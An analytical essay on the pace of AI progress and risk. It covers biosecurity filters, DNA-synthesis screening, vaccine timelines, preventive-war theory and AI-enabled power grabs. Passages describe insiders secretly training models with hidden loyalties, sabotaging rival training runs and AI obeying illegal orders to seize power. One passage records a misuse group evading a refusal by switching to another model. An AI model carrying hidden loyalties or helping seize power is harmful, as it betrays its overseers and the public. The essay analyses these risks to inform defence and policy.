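Developers tightened their safeguards before they had proof that their models could enable biological misuse. Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because small in-house trials had shown that its models gave novices notable help. The next month, OpenAI told Axios that it expected successors to its o3 model to reach its "high" risk level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI defines that level as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. When it released GPT-5 that August, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as high-risk as a precaution. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models the same way.

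The main safeguard is classifiers like those in Fable 5. When Anthropic launched that model, it acknowledged that it had tuned them cautiously and that they sometimes blocked harmless requests, which hinders biologists. In September it released its next model, described in its *System Card* (2026), again as a filtered version, Fable 5.1, and a restricted one, Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new kind of weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not meet this threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion and noted that much of it depended on slow evaluations by people. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for the threshold since May. If models improve faster than people can evaluate them, a company's model could cross the threshold some time before the company finds out.

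A model's filters also protect the public only from people using that model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes operations the company disrupted over eight months. Five involved biological research that could have supported weapons, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). In one case, when Claude refused a request, the group sent it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that nobody could tell from these cases whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, because the same research can be used to develop vaccines. The people involved were scientists, so the cases provide no evidence about novices.

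No American law required Anthropic to build its filters or publish its findings. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biological research calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but governments have done more about DNA.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies or print it on benchtop machines. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This defence doesn't depend on which AI model, if any, the customer used.

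The American government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an order from President Trump overrode that in mid-2025 and left the future of screening uncertain, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. The replacement was issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order, and takes full effect in October 2027.

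*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new policy as stronger than the old one. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use NIST-tested screening software, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must not run any job the software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years.

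The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, and a future president could revise it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress has not yet passed one.

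NIST may also struggle to keep to the timetable. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling to American laboratories. The work is still unfinished, and the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

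AI also makes screening harder, because a protein designed by a model may not resemble anything on the list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a proof of concept, built by Google DeepMind, for marking AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can recognise them. The mark would help only with proteins from tools whose developers add it.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines took

Screening lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and vaccines reduce the harm if one does. Covid-19 shows how long vaccines take to reach people. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months after the genome was published. About half of the world's people had completed a first course by January 2022, two years after publication.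 In low-income countries, only about a quarter of people had received one dose or more three years after publication.

Designing the vaccine was the quick part. Most of the first 11 months went on trials and building up manufacturing, and most of the next 13 on making and distributing billions of doses. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save little time unless it also sped up these other steps. The first 11 months went fast because researchers had already studied two related coronaviruses, and an attacker would have no reason to choose a virus that defenders were well prepared for.

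In 2021, the G7 governments backed a target of having a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Meeting it depends on work done beforehand, such as testing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* that a vaccine in 100 days would have prevented more than 8 million deaths from Covid-19, though millions of people would still have died.

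Earlier detection would start the 100 days sooner. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gains about 20 days:

**days gained = doubling time × log₂(infections at late detection ÷ infections at early detection)**

Health agencies already test sewage, mostly for viruses they know. A laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample to notice an unknown virus, and human viruses are only a tiny part of that material. SecureBio does this at sites in the United States, but it's expensive and most of the world has nothing like it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted by Wang, calls screening only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

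### How long the exposed period might be

The table dates the first clear warning to May 2025, when Anthropic tightened its safeguards, and the end of the response to October 2027, when the American screening rules take full effect. The start delay is zero because officials had been working on screening since 2023. The buffer of 4 to 7 months is borrowed from hacking, where AISI measured that lag for open-weight models.

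| When AI began to give novices serious help (months) | Work time | Warning time | Buffer | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the models of May 2025 | 29 | 0 | 4–7 | 22–25 |
| With Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 29 | 11 | 4–7 | 11–14 |
| Not before October 2027 | 29 | 29 or more | any | 0 |

The laboratory trial counts against the first row, and the evidence does not settle which of the other rows is right. The exposed periods are also underestimates for any threat that screening alone can't stop, or that comes through a buyer the American rules don't cover. But a novice who starts on release day still has to learn laboratory work. Participants in the trial had 156 hours each, and about 6% finished. An attacker's learning time therefore gives society longer to prepare, though better advice from AI would shorten it.

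### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI can be misused in biology, but they disagree with people who want governments to keep dangerous models out of circulation. They call such a measure extraordinary when it takes effect before any harm has been demonstrated, restricts companies rather than the people who would do the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be.

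Like Toner, they think restriction would eventually fail. The treaties against nuclear weapons were enormously costly, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. A government determined to stop the spread would have to license releases, then control open-weight models, and perhaps restrict the movement of researchers. If a single technical advance then made such models cheap to train, society would have few other defences against them.

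Some would focus on building society's resilience. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so society can act now by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) adds that AI can expand these defences, and that this deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

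This argument is persuasive about where defences should end up, but less so about the years before they exist. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that governments neglect resilience because it needs many agencies and legislatures to cooperate, which the American government has become bad at. The screening rules support their explanation, since they were 15 months late and cover only part of the market. If resilience takes four years even when almost everyone involved supports it, a few months of restriction won't be enough, but they are still worth having. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this, saying that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

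### Whether more investment favours attackers

Better AI strengthens both sides, so it matters which gains more as both put in more effort. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this in 2019. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their work on cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little, and defenders once both invest a lot. A simplified version explains why. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that both sides search equally hard, and that defenders fix whatever they find. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

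**usable flaws = 100 × share the attacker finds × (1 − share the defender finds)**

If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use. At 50% the attacker has 25, and at 90% only 9 again. Better tools help attackers up to the halfway point and defenders after that. (Open-source maintainers have been unable to fix most of what AI has found for them, which delays the second half.)

The pattern doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that results varied widely, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. It also names biotechnology as a field where the spread of AI might pose an unacceptable risk, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something a weaker model helped to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers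 currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

DNA screening might follow the more hopeful pattern. While few suppliers screen, a refused buyer can go elsewhere, so the first investments in screening achieve little. As coverage approaches the whole market, each additional supplier that screens matters more. Vaccines are less likely to follow this pattern, because a more capable model doesn't much speed up the factories and trials that defenders need.

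### Weaker tools, sooner

Gradual release may also help attackers earlier than sudden release would. Suppose a company holds its system back for 24 months and then releases it, giving attackers a 1% chance of success per attempt. If the company instead released weaker versions first, attackers would have a 0.3% chance from month 6 and a 0.6% chance from month 12, before the release of the full system in month 24. Attackers again make two attempts a year.

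| Plan | Defences ready in month | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden release | 36 | 0.020 |
| Gradual release, defenders no quicker | 36 | 0.035 |
| Gradual release, defenders nine months quicker | 27 | 0.020 |
| Gradual release, defenders a year quicker | 24 | 0.015 |

In this example, releasing weaker versions is safer only if it brings the defences forward by more than nine months. It is not clear that it has done so in practice. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the companies warned repeatedly that their models might help novices, yet the United States was late in replacing its earlier screening policy. The warnings may have helped to win the stricter rules and the DNA industry's support, but the work was still slow.

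Publishing a model's test results while withholding the model works best in biology, where defenders mostly need to know that the danger is coming. A DNA supplier can start screening its orders without the model, whereas a software team can hardly find the flaws in its own code without such a model.

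## Sudden shifts of power between states and inside them

Warning of a dangerous new ability can prompt a DNA supplier to start screening its orders, but a government that hears a rival is about to become much stronger could also attack while it can still win. An AI system could therefore lead to war even if it did exactly what its owners wanted and they had no plan to use it against anybody.

### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

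In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight instead of making a deal. War is costly, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both be better off dividing whatever they are disputing according to those odds. One obstacle is that governments hide their real strength and bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to keep its word.

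In a preventive war, a government attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe it, but knows that its rival will be able to demand more once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

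Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable, and Germany could not have relied much on a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

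Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift has to be. For leaders who care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition is:

**fight now if: shift in the odds × (1 − share that war destroys) > share that war destroys**

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year. The rising state would have a 40% chance of winning a war today, and a new weapon will raise that to 80%. War would destroy 20% of the value, so the winner would get 80 a year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60% chance of getting 80, which is worth 48 a year on average. If it waits, the rising state could expect 64 a year from a war (80% of 80) and would not settle for less. That would leave the declining state at most 36, so it does better by fighting now. In the formula, the 0.4 shift in the chance of winning times the 0.8 of the value that survives a war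 is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 that war destroys. If the weapon raised the rising state's chance only to 50%, that state would settle for 40, and the declining state could keep 60 by waiting.

The cost of war makes a large difference to the result.

| Share that war destroys | Shift in the odds needed to make fighting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
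| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% or more | no shift is large enough |

### How much the speed of the shift matters

Powell's argument is about shifts that are both large and rapid, and in the example the odds change all at once. If the change took years, the rising state could pay its rival to keep the peace in the meantime. How much those payments are worth depends on how heavily leaders discount the future, meaning how much less they value a benefit next year than the same benefit today. Powell's general condition includes this discount between one round of bargaining and the next. Extending it over several years gives:

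**fight now if: (rival's later odds × discount for the wait − rival's odds today) × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed**

With a discount of 5% a year, a shift from 40% to 80% that takes one year still leads to war, because (0.95 × 0.8 − 0.4) × 0.8 is 0.29, which is above 0.2. If the shift takes five years, the result is 0.175, so a peaceful deal is possible, but the rising state would have to hand over about 89 of the 100 a year until the shift was complete. If leaders discounted the future by only 1% a year, the shift would have to take about 21 years for a peaceful deal to be possible.

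In theory, slowing a shift in power can therefore prevent a war that the shift would otherwise cause. But an extra year or two may do very little if the leaders are patient, or if the rising state won't compensate its rival.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American leaders knew they would eventually lose this advantage, and they had four years in which to attack first.

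Some people wanted American leaders to consider a preventive attack. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is another well-known example, though he mostly argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

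The American government tried negotiation, and in June 1946 its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The authority could have violators punished, and no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Baruch's timetable required the Soviets to stop their own programme while the Americans were still armed, while the Soviet timetable required the Americans to disarm before anybody could check what the Soviets were building. Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition, and the talks failed.

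It isn't clear that any timetable would have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and he may never have intended to stop it. In this case, the sudden demonstration of a new ability did make the Soviet Union respond sooner, but it responded by building a rival bomb.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly, probably mainly because of the losses a war would have brought. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of his book *Tempting Fate*, Paul Avey (2019) describes how weak the American arsenal was. It held 9 warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target.

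American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought two. They expected to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union slowly from Britain and the Middle East, and then raise an army large enough to retake the lost territory. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that even atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Such a war could easily have destroyed half of what the two sides were competing for, and in Powell's model no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that destructive.

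The model leaves out two other factors. American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb later than it arrived, and in July 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, so the last good moment to attack never seemed to have come. Many officials also found preventive war repugnant, and a major review of American strategy in 1950 rejected it for that reason and because it probably would not succeed.

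The Soviet Union was the weaker side in these years and did not attack either. It blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, before it had its own bomb, but Avey argues that its leaders kept the crisis small because they feared a nuclear war. When the Americans supplied the city by air, the Soviets gave up the blockade. Avey admits there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders reasoned about Berlin itself.

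The four quantities show that the monopoly achieved little as a period of preparation. Counting from August 1945, the buffer lasted 48 months, and serious work on international control began after 10. The first global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in March 1970, 285 months after that work began. The exposed period, from the end of the buffer to the treaty, was therefore 247 months. The world survived it, but not because the response was ready.

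The case is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. War was unattractive because there were few bombs and the Soviet army was strong. A new technology that let its owner win with few losses would lower the threshold towards the one in the first row of the table.

### Why preventive wars are rare

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro doubt that the usual version of the commitment problem explains many wars, because economic growth shifts power too slowly to be the main danger. They point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to build new military forces. Such forces take time to build, so a rival that can see the investment can threaten to attack before they are ready, which gives the government good reason not to begin.

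The danger comes from investments that rivals cannot see. A government that can hide its investments may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion. Kocher's plain-language account of this argument, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration feared a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. By contrast, Japan and West Germany grew rapidly in the 1980s without alarming the United States, because neither turned its wealth into a powerful military.

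Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) describes the shift in power these weapons bring as different in kind from most, and perhaps all, other military changes.

Rivals may also be able to learn about each other's intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019) describes a model in which the declining state responds with limited containment, which gives a hostile rival less reason to fake cooperation. Cooperation then reveals enough about the rival's intentions to avert a preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. This works only if the two sides don't already know that their goals conflict.

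On this account, secrecy is more dangerous than speed, but speed still matters because it gives rivals less time to notice an investment and respond. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre years before it is finished, but they can't show what the models inside it can do, and companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves. A jump in capability could therefore turn a data centre that everybody had known about for years into a military threat within weeks.

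### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state racing to build it alone would threaten its rivals whether or not the system was aligned. Losing control of it would endanger everybody, while a state that kept control might be able to disable another country's infrastructure, find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, and so dictate terms.

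Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. Spies could steal information, insiders could tamper with training data, and hackers could quietly make a training run produce a poor model. If that failed, a government could openly attack the cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. They think the AI standoff already exists to some extent and could delay superintelligence long enough for governments to agree on inspections.

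Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and analysts at RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear launch is obvious, but it is hard to say when an AI project becomes intolerable. Governments may not know how far ahead a rival is. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, particularly if the rival has copies of its models and spare data centres, whereas a nuclear reply would be devastating. A government that doubts its rivals would notice, or that expects to recover quickly, has less reason to hold back.

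Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They want governments to say in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, to put data centres far from cities and to let each other inspect them. Those measures would bring AI closer to the transparent case in which Debs and Monteiro expect peace. Without them, the proposal looks more like Iraq, where one side attacked on suspicion.

The prediction that rivals "will act" is also too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States had not attacked by the time China tested its bomb in 1964. Covert sabotage is less drastic than bombing, so governments would probably use it more readily, but this history doesn't support treating it as certain.

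Gradual progress helps here mainly if rivals can follow it. A government that knows it is six months behind a competitor and expects to catch up has less to fear than one that suddenly learns it is years behind. But a public release may be less alarming than a secret system of the same strength, because rivals can use the public one and find out what it does.

### When AI obeys only a few people

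Powell's argument also covers struggles inside a country. A group that expects to lose a temporary advantage may stage a coup because the other side can't credibly promise to share power later.

Most attempts to seize power need the cooperation of many people, which has been an important protection. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what happens when AI systems can do the work of the people who might refuse.

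AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by replacing people who might expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that one needs 1,000 people and that each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does the work of all but 20 of them, the chance that nobody exposes the plot rises to about 82%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey even his illegal orders. Someone inside a company could secretly train its models to serve him, and the hidden loyalty could then spread to every agency that bought the models. Or a few people could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

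Better alignment doesn't remove the danger that someone will use AI to seize power, and may make it worse, since a perfectly obedient system would carry out illegal orders. The proposed remedy is to build AI systems that refuse to help anybody seize power, have outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to the strongest systems. Developers would have to decide whose orders the systems should follow, which is a political question as well as a technical one.

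Staged release has a drawback here, because restricting a powerful model to a few trusted users gives them an advantage over everybody else. Sharing Mythos Preview among about 200 organisations, as Anthropic did, is much safer in this respect than giving it to a single government agency. A restricted release could include courts, legislatures and auditors as well as security teams, so that the institutions that check a government's power are not the last to get the model.

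Opening the model to everyone at once would spread the advantage further, but it would give up the protection against misuse. The risk of a coup is greatest when a large jump in capability stays private, and a sudden public release at least ends that exclusive access.

### A century of decisions in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that too many important decisions would arrive at once, so people could handle the transition badly even if no war breaks out, nobody seizes power and the AI systems are aligned.

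MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI copies grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI did as much research as all human researchers combined, total research effort would grow about 13-fold in the following year. They conclude that technology could then advance as much in a decade as it otherwise would in a century.

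One thought experiment illustrates such rapid change by compressing the last hundred years into ten. On that timescale, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought he and the others involved would have chosen a very different and riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

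People and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. The EU needed 38 months of serious work to write and apply its duties for general-purpose models. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance in 38 months as far as it now does in almost 32 years. The decisions to be made would include what to do about new weapons, whether any AI systems deserve legal rights, and who may claim resources in space. Some of these decisions would be hard to reverse.

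The forecast is much more speculative than the warning about slow institutions. More research effort doesn't bring equally more progress, because ideas get harder to find and many experiments can't be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far short of a tenfold acceleration across all technology. But even a twofold acceleration would halve the time lawmakers have to respond to a given advance.

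MacAskill and Moorhouse think aligned AI could do a great deal to help people decide faster and better. But some problems may come before AI advisers are good enough, and legislatures and courts will still have fixed procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, are possible only in advance, because whoever wins the race will have much less reason to sign such an agreement afterwards.

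That last proposal faces Fearon's commitment problem. A company or country that signs an agreement while it is weak can break it once it is strong. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend spreading data centres and chip production among many democratic countries, which is a better answer because no country has to rely on a promise if several control the chips. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals take compensating territory.

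Fast progress could bring longer lives and much greater wealth, and a delay would postpone those benefits too. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall. Their argument is a stronger case for starting work now on the decisions that will take longest than for slowing everything down.

### Losing influence without any jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that avoiding sudden jumps in AI capability would keep people safe. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a long series of small improvements, without a war, a coup or an AI rebellion.

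Their starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage even when politicians would rather ignore them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments could do well while giving much less attention to what people need.

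Power can shift inside a state without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI more necessary. Companies use some of their growing AI profits to influence laws and public opinion. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and AI also makes voters' beliefs easier to influence.

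At first, people might be richer than ever but have less and less influence. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, until some people struggled to afford necessities in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if every system obeyed a company that was responding to the market.

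Labour's share of income has stayed roughly stable for more than a century, through electricity and computers, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will shrink it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI might eventually do almost all of those too. It is uncertain whether AI will do so. The labour market effects seen since ChatGPT's release are much milder than those they describe, though the fall in hiring of young people resembles the early drop in investment in human skills that they expect.

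Their argument shows that slow change is not enough, but pace can still matter. In an invented example, labour's share of income starts at 60%, and below 30% workers have too little leverage to get a remedy passed. People start working on a remedy once the share has fallen by 10 points, and the remedy takes six years. If the share falls by 5 points a year, they start in year 2 and finish in year 8, when the share is 20%, which is too late. If it falls by 1 point a year, they start in year 10 and finish in year 16, when the share is still 44%.

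The slower decline helps only because people in the example notice the total fall. If they instead acted only when the share dropped by 3 points in a single year, they would respond to the fast decline too late and never respond to the slow one, which would continue until the leverage was gone. Schools similarly let the 29 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT pass without acting.

Kulveit and colleagues also think pace matters, since they expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt. But the calculation used for the other cases doesn't fit theirs, because the danger doesn't become widely available on a particular date and a late response might not work. The useful deadline is the point at which people lose the power to insist on a remedy. To act before then, governments would have to track measures such as labour's share of income and the share of tax that comes from wages, and decide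 in advance how large a fall would trigger action.
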